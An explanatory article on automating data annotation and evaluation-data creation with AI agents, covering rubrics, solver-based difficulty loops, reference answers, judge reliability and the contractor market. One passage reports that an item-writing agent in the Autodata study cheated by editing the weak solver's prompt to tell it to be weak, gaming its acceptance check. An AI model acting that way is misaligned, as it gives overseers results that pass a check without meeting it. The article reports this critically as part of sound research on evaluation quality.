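# Automating data annotation and evaluation-data creation with AI agents

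## What annotation and evaluation data consist of, and who makes them

Annotation means attaching judgments to material so that a machine-learning system can learn from it. An annotator may mark which of two chatbot answers is better, whether a step in a proof is correct, or when a speaker in a recording begins to talk. Evaluation data consists of questions and tasks, along with a way to grade the answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need large amounts of both, and the two overlap. Developers can use the same graded task to test a model, by only recording the score, or to train it, by using the score to adjust the model. People used to write nearly all of this data by hand. AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps towards a goal, now do much of this work, alone or with experts who direct and check them.

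### One item and its parts

A dataset is made up of items. Each item is a question or task, together with whatever a grader needs to assess an answer. *DAYJOB* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of items for comparing models, made by Surge AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. In one item from its tax edition, published in October 2026, a woman named Anna plans to sell her condo, which she moved out of in August 2024. She wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes.

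US tax rules let home sellers exclude up to $250,000 of gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. If Anna lived there without a break until she left, she would have about 34 months of residence in the five years before an October 2026 closing and about 31 months before a January 2027 closing, so either date meets the requirement. The count falls to 24 months around the end of August 2027, and she could lose the exclusion if the sale slips beyond that. Anna asked about only the first two dates, but a good adviser would still warn her about the deadline. OpenAI's Astra model never mentioned it in five attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Opus mentioned it in all five.

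The table below shows the parts of the item. Only the facts of the case come from Surge AI. The wording in the right-hand column, the points and the adversarial variant are invented for illustration.

| Part | What it is | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The request that the model receives, often with files | "I moved out of my condo in August 2024. Is it better for taxes to close in October 2026 or January 2027? My records are attached." |
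| Reference answer | An answer that graders treat as correct or exemplary and compare with others | "Either date lets you exclude up to $250,000 of gain. The sale goes on your 2026 return in the first case and your 2027 return in the second. Do not let it slip past the end of August 2027, or you may lose the exclusion." |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria for grading answers to this one item | (1) Finds that October 2026 qualifies, 3 points. (2) Finds that January 2027 qualifies, 3 points. (3) Gives the $250,000 limit, 2 points. (4) Names the right tax year for each date, 2 points. (5) Warns of the August 2027 deadline, 5 points. |
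| Reasoning trace | The written steps that lead to an answer | "Five years back from January 2027 is January 2022. That leaves 31 months of residence, and she needs 24. When does the count drop to 24? End of August 2027. Closings get delayed, so she should know." |
| Label | A judgment that an annotator attaches to an answer | "Answer A fails criterion 5," or "Answer B is better than answer A." |
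| Adversarial variant | A version that tries to draw a failure out of the model | Anna adds: "My realtor says I have until August 2029, five years after I moved out. Please just confirm that." |

Each criterion is a single requirement that an answer either passes or fails. An answer like Astra's that got everything else right would pass four of the five invented criteria and earn 10 of the 15 points. In Surge AI's stricter benchmark, an attempt passes only if it satisfies at least 95% of the criteria, so a single miss fails the attempt on any rubric with fewer than 20 criteria. The best model on the tax edition, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, partly because of this threshold, so the figure does not mean that it got nine-tenths of the tax work wrong.

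People can grade answers or transcripts, but at scale a model called a judge usually does it. Papers also call this model a verifier, a grader or an autograder. Developers then have to check the judge, usually against a gold set, a small set of items that trusted people have labelled. For example, a few tax lawyers might mark 50 answers to Anna's question, and the developers would count how often the judge's marks match the lawyers'.

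A solver is a model that attempts an item so that the item's author can measure its difficulty. Authors often compare a weak solver with a strong one, because an item that both pass or both fail does little to distinguish them. For example, the results of the solvers Astra and Opus on the deadline did not overlap.

A hard item isn't necessarily a good one, because its difficulty can come from something other than the construct, which is the ability or tendency that the test's makers want to measure. In Anna's case, the construct is professional judgment, especially noticing what a client does not know to ask. An illegible scan of her records would also lower scores, but the item would then mostly measure image reading. The adversarial variant has a different construct, whether the target model (the model under test) gives in to a confident false claim, so it needs its own rubric even though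 the tax law is the same.

### Why professionals write rubrics

A program can grade the code a model writes, so nobody has to read it. A developer gives the model a coding problem, lets it try many times, runs each attempt against a set of tests, and adjusts the model towards the attempts that passed. The same procedure works for mathematics problems with a known final answer.

In *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) traces the current market for expert data to the lack of objective tests for most work outside software engineering. AI companies had trained their chatbots on people's ratings of answers, which produced models that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because models could check their own code and improve by trial and error. To create tests for other work, such as financial analysis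 and advertising copy, the companies have collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to write down in detail what a good piece of work contains.

A simple script cannot grade Anna's item reliably. If it searched for the words "August 2027," it would also pass an answer telling her that the August 2027 deadline did not apply to her. A judge with a rubric can tell that answer from a correct one, provided that someone who knows tax law has included the deadline in the rubric.

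*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), calls the missing test a verification gap. It defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, independent of one another, and open to reproducible checking. It also distinguishes rubrics by their level of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, and an analytic rubric yields a score for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides only whether each one holds. The rubric in the table is atomic.

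Independent criteria are hard to write. Criteria 1 and 2 in the table, for example, both depend on the two-out-of-five-years rule, so an answer that misstates the rule could lose six points for one mistake. A careful reviewer would probably merge them.

Chen and colleagues also sort criteria by source. Some restate what the task asks for, some apply professional norms such as statutes, and others reflect expectations that users hold but never state. The August 2027 warning is of the third kind. Because nothing in Anna's question points to it, a rubric writer who works only from the question will tend to leave it out, which is one argument for hiring people who have advised real clients. Rubrics can also grade the reasoning trace instead of the final answer, to catch a correct conclusion that rests on faulty steps.

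### The people who do the work

Data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit professionals as contractors, organize them into projects and sell the results to AI developers. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting platform for software engineers and moved into training data when AI developers kept asking for experts. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

Dzieza found listings for a wide range of occupations, including lawyers, management consultants, chefs, police sergeants, wildlife-conservation scientists and rental-counter clerks, and one for experts in the humor of North American teenagers. A Mercor listing on jobRxiv, *Mathematics Domain Expert*, is for senior mathematicians to write problem specifications, reference solutions and proofs. There is also work for generalists. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces a recruiting email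 that Mercor sent to the science writer John Horgan in November 2026. The email describes people who write prompts and reference answers and grade model output on general reasoning.

A typical task combines several of the parts in the table. On one Mercor project, hundreds of people each wrote a prompt, the ideal response to it, and a detailed checklist of criteria that defined that response. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Some projects also require the prompt to be a "stumper," one that the client's current model fails. In larger projects, teams of bankers or lawyers play the staff of a fictional company and produce a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. A second team then uses these documents to write tasks that a model fails.

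Questions that stump models get harder to write as models improve. A linguist in Dzieza's account had submitted three or four rubrics a week for most of a year. By late 2025, the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language, the linguist struggled to finish even one rubric a week, and the project closed. This limits the supply of expert items, which depends partly on experts finding something the model gets wrong.

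It is uncertain how many people do this work. Mercor reports around 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. According to Fortune (2026), the company also says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. It is odd that these figures match, since one is a weekly count and the other a yearly total of hires. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, and TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports Mercor's claim of more than five million experts in its network. These larger figures presumably count everyone who has signed up, including people without work.

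Some contractors log 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, summarizing a Bloomberg report from late 2025, puts Mercor's payments at over $1.5 million a day. Spread across 30,000 people, that is roughly $350 each per week, or seven hours of work at $50 an hour. The payment and headcount figures come from slightly different dates, but they suggest that most people work part-time or irregularly.

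Advertised hourly pay varies widely. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller platform, for jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Surge AI has offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour, for 10 to 20 hours a week, to people who can write research questions, answers and evaluation materials.

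High hourly rates do not guarantee a secure income, because projects pause and end without notice. Nearly every worker who spoke to Dzieza about Mercor reported that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on. In one case, Mercor ended a video-tagging project for Meta that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour. Futurism cites a study led by the labor researcher Tim Newman in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year.

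This pressure also affects the data. The firms sell verified human expertise, so they forbid contractors to use AI, and Mercor monitors contractors' computers to enforce the ban. After the target time per task dropped from eight hours to three and a half, one contractor nevertheless asked two chatbots how to write a prompt they could not answer, then used a third to make the prompt sound more human. Employees of data firms say they constantly struggle to screen out such material. Some data described as human-written is therefore written with AI help, and when agents are compared with paid experts, some of those experts may have been rushing and using chatbots.

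### What the data firms have to gain

Data firms publish much of the evidence on how well AI performs professional work, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Surge AI sells tax experts' labor, and a tax benchmark that the best models fail nine times out of ten helps it market that labor. Its announcement of the results also describes the careers of the experts who wrote the tasks. This commercial interest doesn't make the scores false, but Surge AI chose the tasks, the threshold and the example of Anna.

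Mercor got quite different results when it hired 12 licensed junior accountants to complete simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). The accountants scored about 37% on average, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes.

The two findings are compatible. Mercor used medium-length tasks with clear instructions, whereas Surge AI's assignments have a median of 30 files and include conflicting records and problems that the client never mentions. This suggests that experts' remaining advantage lies more in deciding what needs doing than in doing it. But neither firm tested how much expert labor it takes to produce a good dataset, and both have a commercial interest in saying that experts are still needed. Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models)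 as on salaries, which points towards more automation. That ratio probably leaves out payments to contractors, so it does not show that models have replaced them.

### Three degrees of automation

The word "automated" covers several different ways of producing an item. In the simplest, someone calls a model once, asking for example for a tax question about selling a home, with a reference answer and a rubric, and adds whatever comes back to the dataset. This is cheap, but no step checks whether the question is trivial or the answer is wrong.

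A fixed pipeline runs several steps in an order that a programmer set in advance. For example, one model call drafts a question and answer, a second answers the question without seeing the first answer, and a script discards the item if the two answers disagree. The pipeline can reject a bad item, but it can identify and repair the fault only if the programmer foresaw that particular fault.

An agent tests its own output and uses the result to choose its next step. It might draft Anna's case, run several solvers on it, and find that all of them mention the August 2027 deadline. It could then remove the move-out date from the question, so that solvers have to find it in a utility bill among 30 other files, and test the item again. An agent differs from a pipeline because it revises in response to what it observes, not because it makes more model calls, since a pipeline may make more.

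Each of these arrangements can include experts. An expert such as a tax lawyer can read the output of a single call, review the items a pipeline keeps, or give an agent grounding material, which is the source documents it builds items from, such as statutes, court opinions, papers or code changes. Surge AI describes a process led by people for its tax benchmark, in which experts start from real professional situations, write the records, expected outcomes and criteria, and put each task through three layers of expert review.

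Unlike a single call, an agent that keeps rewriting an item until certain solvers fail may exploit those solvers' quirks without making the item harder for any other model. The standard precaution is to test the item on a held-out solver whose results the agent never sees.

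## Writing questions and tasks at the right difficulty

A question that is too easy or too hard for every model is of little use for testing or training. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, has a model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. When all the answers score the same, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

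Models that write questions often miss this middle range. In *SwS* (2025), one model wrote competition-style mathematics problems for training four others. The system kept only the problems that the model in training solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, about 35% of the total. The two largest groups were problems that the model always solved and problems that it never solved. Instead of discarding most of the problems, an agent can look at how the solvers did and write better ones.

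### How an agent adjusts difficulty

Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, built such an agent at Meta. In their main experiment it writes questions about computer science papers. The agent, called the orchestrator, directs other models through these steps:

1. A model called the challenger reads a paper and writes a short context, one question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria.
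2. A quality check rejects questions with visible faults, such as a context that gives the answer away or a question that only tests recall.
3. The weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, answers three times. It sees the context and the question but not the paper. A judge scores each answer against the rubric.
4. If the weak solver scores low enough, the strong solver, a Qwen model about 100 times larger, also answers three times.
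5. If the question fails at any point, the orchestrator sends the challenger a list of the failed questions and the reasons. The challenger then writes a new question from a different angle. The loop ends when a question passes or the agent runs out of steps.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and are roughly the share of the rubric's points that an answer earned. The orchestrator accepts a question only if the weak solver averages below 0.5, the strong solver averages at least 0.65, and the gap between them is at least 20 percentage points. The gap condition matters only when both averages are near their limits, such as 0.48 and 0.66, which are 18 points apart. Meta's *Autodata*, a blog post from April 2026, used looser limits, including a weak average of up to 0.65, and the instructions printed in the later paper's appendix still contain them.

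Suppose a paper studies an email provider whose spam filter retrains every night on the messages that users reported as spam in the past 30 days. The filter moves the spam it catches to a junk folder that few users open. The context given to the solvers includes all of this.

| Round | Question | Weak solver | Strong solver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why might a spam filter get worse when it retrains every night on user reports? | 0.74 | Not run | Rejected as too easy |
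| 2 | How many days after the filter first blocks a scam will it let half the copies through again? | 0.22 | 0.37 | Rejected as too hard for both |
| 3 | The filter now blocks nearly every copy of a pharmacy scam, and the scammers keep sending it unchanged. How well will the filter block it over the next three months? | 0.41 | 0.78 | Accepted with a gap of 37 points |

In round 1, a solver can earn most of the points with general remarks about mistaken reports and changing tactics. In round 2, the answer depends on a measurement in the paper, which neither solver can see. In round 3, a solver has to notice that users stop reporting a scam once the filter blocks it. After 30 days the training data no longer contains the scam, so the filter starts letting it through, users report it, and the cycle repeats. The weak solver assumes that the filter will keep blocking the scams it already blocks.

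### What the loop produced

For comparison, Kulikov and colleagues had the same challenger write questions from the same papers in response to a single prompt. On these questions, the weak solver averaged 0.677 and the strong solver 0.696, a gap of 0.019. On the questions the loop accepted, the averages were 0.458 and 0.772, a gap of 0.314. Each accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. Of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the weak solver and 13% because the strong solver could not answer it reliably either. The first attempt was usually a broad summary question, and later attempts moved towards specific algorithm steps or design trade-offs.

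The acceptance rule guarantees part of this increase, because the loop discards any question with a gap below 20 points. With three answers per solver and many rounds per paper, some questions will also pass by luck. Still, the agent's questions do seem to be harder for the weak solver. In a later test, it scored 0.366 on 100 of them and 0.630 on 100 single-prompt questions. The researchers did not report a similar retest of the strong solver.

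The yield was low. More than 10,000 papers produced about 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check cut these to 1,300 by removing questions that referred to the paper, had too little context or had malformed rubrics. The accepted questions took around 18,000 rounds of the loop, or about 14 for each of the 1,300 kept, not counting rounds spent on papers that never produced an accepted question.

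Kulikov and colleagues then used GRPO to train the weak solver on 1,300 items from each source and tested it on held-out questions of both kinds.

| Training data | Score on single-prompt questions | Score on the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Single-prompt questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| The agent's questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

Training on the agent's data gave better results on both tests, including the one that matched the other training set. However, the same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, graded the answers during training and graded the tests, so some of the improvement could come from learning to give answers that Kimi grades highly.

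The advantage was much smaller in an experiment on mathematics and physics. On a benchmark of problems from human-labelled sources, training on single-prompt data raised accuracy from 50.43% to 51.10%, while training on the agent's data raised it to 51.47%. Training also shortened the model's reasoning. On the agent's own validation questions, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right were ones where the model had previously run out of space before finishing.

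### When questions start out too hard

Kulikov and colleagues based their legal questions on court opinions and other public legal documents. The challenger took a legal principle from a document and invented a new client whose problem depended on it. A single prompt produced questions that were too hard for the weak solver. The weak solver averaged 0.159 and the strong solver 0.717, so most of the questions would have passed the rule used for computer science. But on many of them the weak solver scored zero in four or five of its five attempts, which leaves almost no training signal for GRPO.

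A judge, again Kimi, therefore replaced the fixed limits. The judge reads the results of five weak attempts and three strong ones, then either accepts the question or suggests a change, such as requiring the solver to apply a court's rule step by step instead of reciting it. Its instructions also warn against raising scores by loosening the rubric.

After an average of 4.98 rounds, the weak solver's average score had risen to 0.283, while the strong solver's had barely changed, at 0.698. The gap had narrowed from 56 to 41 points, but the questions were better for training because the weak solver's scores on a given question varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 7.9 to 12.6 points.

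The researchers trained the weak solver on 2,800 legal items from each source and tested it on PRBench-Legal, a set of 500 questions with expert-written rubrics. With GPT-5 as the grader, the weak solver scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on single-prompt data and 0.441 after training on the agent's data. The strong solver scored 0.404 without extra training. The ranking was the same with Kimi as the grader.

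This is better evidence than the computer science results because the test came from outside the project and a second model graded it. But the agents were writing for this particular benchmark. Their instructions described its style and typical scores, and the loop shortened the questions from about 1,600 to 900 characters, closer to the benchmark's format. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with that format.

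### What a gap between solvers proves

A question that passes Autodata's rule separates two particular solvers according to one judge, but its rubric may still be wrong. Kulikov and colleagues argue that the strong solver helps to guarantee correctness, which is partly true. The strong solver comes from a different developer than Kimi and never sees the reference answer, so a high score means that two separately trained models agree, though both may be making the same mistake. If Kimi had wrongly written that the spam filter would keep blocking the scam, a strong solver that made the same natural assumption could score well by explaining that assumption more fully than the weak solver.

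The quality check would probably not catch this. Its published instructions cover leaked answers, recall questions and the rubric's form, but not whether the rubric's claims match the paper. Kulikov and colleagues also report no expert review of the items in any of the three fields. Kimi wrote the questions, checked them and judged the answers, so if it misunderstood something, the error could pass through every stage.

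The training gains do not show that the items are correct, because faulty items can still be useful for training. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a model write mathematics problems and gave each problem a higher quality score the less often a smaller model solved it. They excluded problems that the smaller model solved in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of attempts. Even so, the harder problems were more likely to have errors in their reference solutions.

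Some versions of the system used the highest-scoring problems as examples for new ones, and the researchers suspect that faulty problems then led to more faulty ones. A version that always started from the original problem set worked better and raised the smaller model's score on a standard mathematics test from 38% to 47%. Training on harder problems helped overall despite the errors. Errors matter more in a test, where a faulty problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

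Kulikov and colleagues found that some of the agent's questions depended too heavily on specific numbers from the paper. The solvers never see the paper, so they can only guess such a number or remember it from their training data. A larger model probably remembers more papers, so the gap between solvers on those questions may partly reflect memory rather than reasoning.

An attempt to improve the agent may have made this worse. A second agent rewrote the first one's instructions, and the share of questions that separated the solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One new instruction was to treat a question as too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the paper.

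In some runs the agent cheated by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without changing the question. The researchers responded by restricting what the agent could do. They did not report testing the questions on a held-out solver.

The rule also limits how hard a question can be, because the strong solver must score at least 0.65. That works for training a small model, but a benchmark for the best models needs questions that those models fail. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a less restrictive filter for questions that require web search. It removes questions that a model can answer without tools and keeps those for which a strong search agent finds the expected answer in at least one of several attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a strong open model, answered only about 40% of the resulting questions. Because one success doesn't show that the expected answer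 is the only correct one, the system also discards questions for which the agent finds a plausible alternative. People then checked a sample of 500 questions.

### Building the answer before the question

In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put more of the work into making sure the answer is right. Their agents build tasks from professional sources such as company filings and court documents, and write the question last.

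One finance task concerns SouthState, a US bank. Its allowance for credit losses, the money it sets aside for loans that may go bad, rose by 33% between December 2024 and June 2025. Total loans grew by 39%, mostly through acquisitions, so the allowance fell from 1.37% to 1.31% of loans. The increase in the allowance alone does not show that the loans became riskier.

To build such a task, one agent finds the relationship in the sources and writes a reference analysis that supports each figure with a quotation. Code checks that the quotations appear in the sources and repeats the arithmetic. A second agent repeats the analysis using the quotations and a list of what to work out, without seeing the answers. A third agent compares the two results and traces each difference to a fault in the task or a mistake by the second agent.

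Once the two analyses agree, an agent writes the question and its scoring rules, which list the values an answer must contain and the errors that fail it outright. One reviewing agent then judges the question from the solver's position. Another checks the question, analysis and scoring rules against the sources. At least 77% of the finished tasks had needed a repair.

The system produced 1,000 finance tasks and 372 law tasks. Experts checked some of these, whereas none checked Autodata's items. Two reviewers with backgrounds in finance checked 186 tasks and found that 174 (93.5%) needed no substantial revision. Nine of the other 12 had scoring rules that required something not requested in the question. One reviewer flagged 14 tasks and the other flagged five, but only four were the same, so there may be faults that neither caught. A legal expert checked 50 law tasks and found a problem in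 one.

For comparison, the researchers had the same main model write complete tasks from the same sources, each in one session. Reference answers were defective in 16 of these 50 tasks, compared with 4 of 50 from the full system. The single-session setup resembles Autodata's single-prompt baseline, so the result doesn't show how VADE would compare with Autodata's loop. It does suggest that a strong model often writes a wrong answer key when nothing checks its work.

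Another experiment tested whether an agent could find the defects just by reading a finished analysis. The researchers took 133 defects that independent reproduction had exposed and gave the uncorrected analyses to two agents to inspect. The agents identified 57% of the defects and missed 32% completely. They did worst when an analysis was internally consistent but the evidence also supported another answer. This is a reason to doubt Autodata's quality check, which also relies on reading a finished item without solving it independently.

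VADE has weaker control over difficulty, because it ranks candidate tasks by the kind of reasoning they seem to need, without running any solvers. The researchers found that these estimates put tasks in a sensible order but underestimated how often models would succeed. Making tasks longer did not make them much harder. Six models' combined pass rate stayed between 33% and 40% whether the scoring rules had five items or more than 20. Models failed more often on judgments that changed the conclusion, such as which definition or version of the data to use.

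Strict scoring also accounts for some of the difficulty. All six models reached the right conclusion about SouthState but failed the task because each added an error. Three, for example, attributed the change in the allowance to the acquisitions, which the sources do not support. The task therefore tests careful reporting as well as financial judgment.

The checking uses a lot of compute. A typical task used 24.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at 400 finance tasks raised its score on the public questions of an outside finance benchmark from 29.6% to 51.9%. The method works only where public sources determine the answer, which rules out much professional work that relies on confidential information.

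### Agents that choose training data

Developers can also have agents select useful items from existing data. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of this. In one experiment, agents chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The model, training procedure and number of examples stayed the same, so only the choice of examples differed.

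The agents proposed a selection rule, trained the model on the data it selected and checked the model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition. They used what they learned to propose the next rule. The researchers tested the final choice on other benchmarks and never showed the agents those results. The best rule favored solutions with direct reasoning and little repetition.

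With randomly chosen examples, the model solved 10 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME (33.3%) at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 14 (46.7%) when the agents chose the examples. The higher figure comes from the best of three runs, selected by 2024 score, and the three runs averaged 40%. Across four held-out benchmarks, the best run raised the average from 59.7% to 65.6%.

Longer searches did not always help. In a version with three groups of agents working in parallel, the average score on the 2024 problems rose from 47.8% to 54.4% in the later part of the search, while the average on the 2025 problems fell from 46.7% to 41.1%. Ding and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents were overfitting, meaning that they were finding rules that suited the 2024 problems in particular.

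Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* that agents also search too narrowly. They asked coding agents to choose 10,000 training examples from 665,000 pairs of images and text. After 10 experiments, Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 33.7 points on eight benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for random selection and 33.3 for the better of two published methods designed for the task. But it tried a new kind of rule in only 27% of its experiments, and in most of the others it adjusted the proportions of different sources.

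Giving the agent summaries of research papers did not improve its results. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method in every experiment, 67% of its experiments tried something new, and its best run reached 34.9. But the average rose only to 34.0, and one run scored 32.6. The agent also saw its scores on these same eight benchmarks as it worked, so the results are weaker evidence of general improvement than Ding and colleagues' held-out tests.

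## Producing reference answers

The VADE experiments showed that a strong model often writes wrong reference answers when nothing checks its work. Training on these answers can teach a model the same mistakes.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write BFF-Bench, a set of 160 questions with reference answers. One question is how a two-year lease of telephones starting on April 1, 2023 affects the accounts for 2023. The customer pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024 and $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The reference answer uses a simplified rule for low-value assets, which spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease. That comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. Someone who counted only the cash paid that year would answer $3,000.

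There are five common ways to obtain a reference answer. The failures in the table are invented.

| Method | What it assumes | How it could fail on the lease question |
|---|---|---|
| An expert writes the answer | The expert knows the subject and has time to check the work | The expert miscounts the months |
| An expert edits a model's draft | The expert will notice the draft's mistakes | The arithmetic looks tidy, so the expert never asks whether the low-value rule applies |
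| Several samples from a model vote | Most samples are right, and the wrong ones differ | Most samples answer $3,000 |
| A stronger model answers with extra information, such as the accounting standard | The information settles the question and the model reads it correctly | The standard sets no dollar limit for "low value," so the model guesses |
| A program or proof checker confirms the answer | The formal version states the same problem as the question | The program confirms that three-quarters of $10,500 is $7,875, but not that this is the right thing to calculate |

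The first method is slow. Each BFF-Bench question took about an hour to write, clean and verify. For a physics problem in a benchmark described below, an expert needed about a day to adapt a calculation from a paper they had co-written.

A mistake in a reference answer can also carry over into a rubric based on it if nobody notices. For *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's benchmark of professional tasks, experts had to submit a reference answer with each task. A model then drafted the rubric from the task and the reference, and experts revised it.

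Editing a draft answer takes less work than writing one, but the editor has to find the errors. MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark, gave judges reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed all 40 and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. Editors would probably catch more of these errors if they solved the problem before reading the draft, just as redoing an analysis in VADE exposed defects that reading it missed.

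### Why voting cannot remove shared mistakes

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times, and each sample independently has a 30% chance of being wrong. The most common answer to each question becomes its reference. In the worst case, all the wrong samples for a question agree, so the reference is wrong whenever more than half of the samples are wrong.

Now suppose the mistakes are unevenly spread. On 20 questions, the model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of samples because of a misconception, such as treating cash paid as the expense. On the other 80, it is wrong 15% of the time. The average error rate is still 30%, because 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%.

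| Samples per question | Wrong references if mistakes are independent | Wrong references if 20 questions trigger a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 16 | 22 |
| 25 | 2 | 20 |

Drawing more samples removes the scattered mistakes but not the 20 misconceptions. Agreement between samples does not reveal the misconceptions either, because samples agree about 90% of the time on those questions and 85% on the others. Adding other models helps only if they have different misconceptions, and models trained on similar data may not.

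Model votes are more useful for deciding which expert answers to recheck than for replacing them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, researchers flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model agreed with the answer key. They compared the flagged questions with the original exams and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions. Replacing the keys with the models' most common answers could have turned correct keys into wrong ones.

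### Expert and model-written references for judges

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much an expert's reference answer helps a model judge answers. Six models answered the 160 finance questions and the 40 MT-Bench questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written one.

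The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single answers matched the human verdicts, as measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written | 0.59 | 0.81 |

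Human-written references helped most on questions that GPT-4o answered incorrectly. GPT-4o's own answers did not help as references there, because it was comparing other models' answers with its own mistakes. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them.

A reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the researchers gave the judges its human-verified answers as references. Average agreement was 0.61 with these references, compared with 0.69 with human-written ones, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. The margins of error for the GPT-4o and human-written references overlap. The human-written references also had an advantage because the people marking the answers had seen them.

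These judges date from 2024, and newer ones can answer more of the questions themselves. Later studies still find that references help, including some written by models. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references from GPT-4o raised the average accuracy of 11 open judges from 72.3% to 79.1%, and weaker judges gained more. This fits the fourth method in the first table, in which a stronger model supplies what the judge lacks. For long pieces of writing, *RAVEL* (2026) found that removing a high-quality reference from a judge's instructions reduced its agreement with expert raters more than removing any other part, including the rubric.

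The benefit of a reference also depends on the prompt. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared three prompts for judges. Judges given the reference and asked for a simple verdict did as well as or better than judges without a reference, but when they were also asked to reason step by step, they did worse than judges without a reference.

### How references mislead judges

A correct reference can still cause errors when many different answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looked for unsupported claims in summaries. The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad cases the judge catches and the share of good cases it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.769 with the original article, 0.552 with only a human-written reference summary, and about 0.62 with both. It tended to report true sentences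 as unsupported when they covered something the reference summary left out.

The same study found the opposite for factual questions, which usually have one right answer. The judge caught 88% of made-up answers when it had a reference answer, and 85% when it had the background information instead.

Some judges also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade against whatever reference they received. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were randomly swapped. It often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation, but GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. A judge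 that follows instructions this closely will also carry any mistake in the reference into its grades.

That mistake can be hard to detect from the judge's explanation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had models look for errors in worked solutions to hard physics questions. When the researchers gave seven judges correct solutions but presented a different, wrong answer as certainly right, the share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged solutions, the judge explained the mismatch by marking a step in the middle of the sound reasoning as wrong.

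The effect also worked in reverse. When the researchers marked a solution's wrong answer as correct, flagging fell by 66 points compared with the true reference. The true reference gave no clear benefit when a solution reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, though there were only 24 such solutions.

Together, these results suggest that judges are most likely to overrule a wrong reference on questions they can already answer correctly, where they need a reference least.

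### How often experts' references are wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many fields. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organizers also kept only questions that leading models failed, which favors questions with wrong reference answers.

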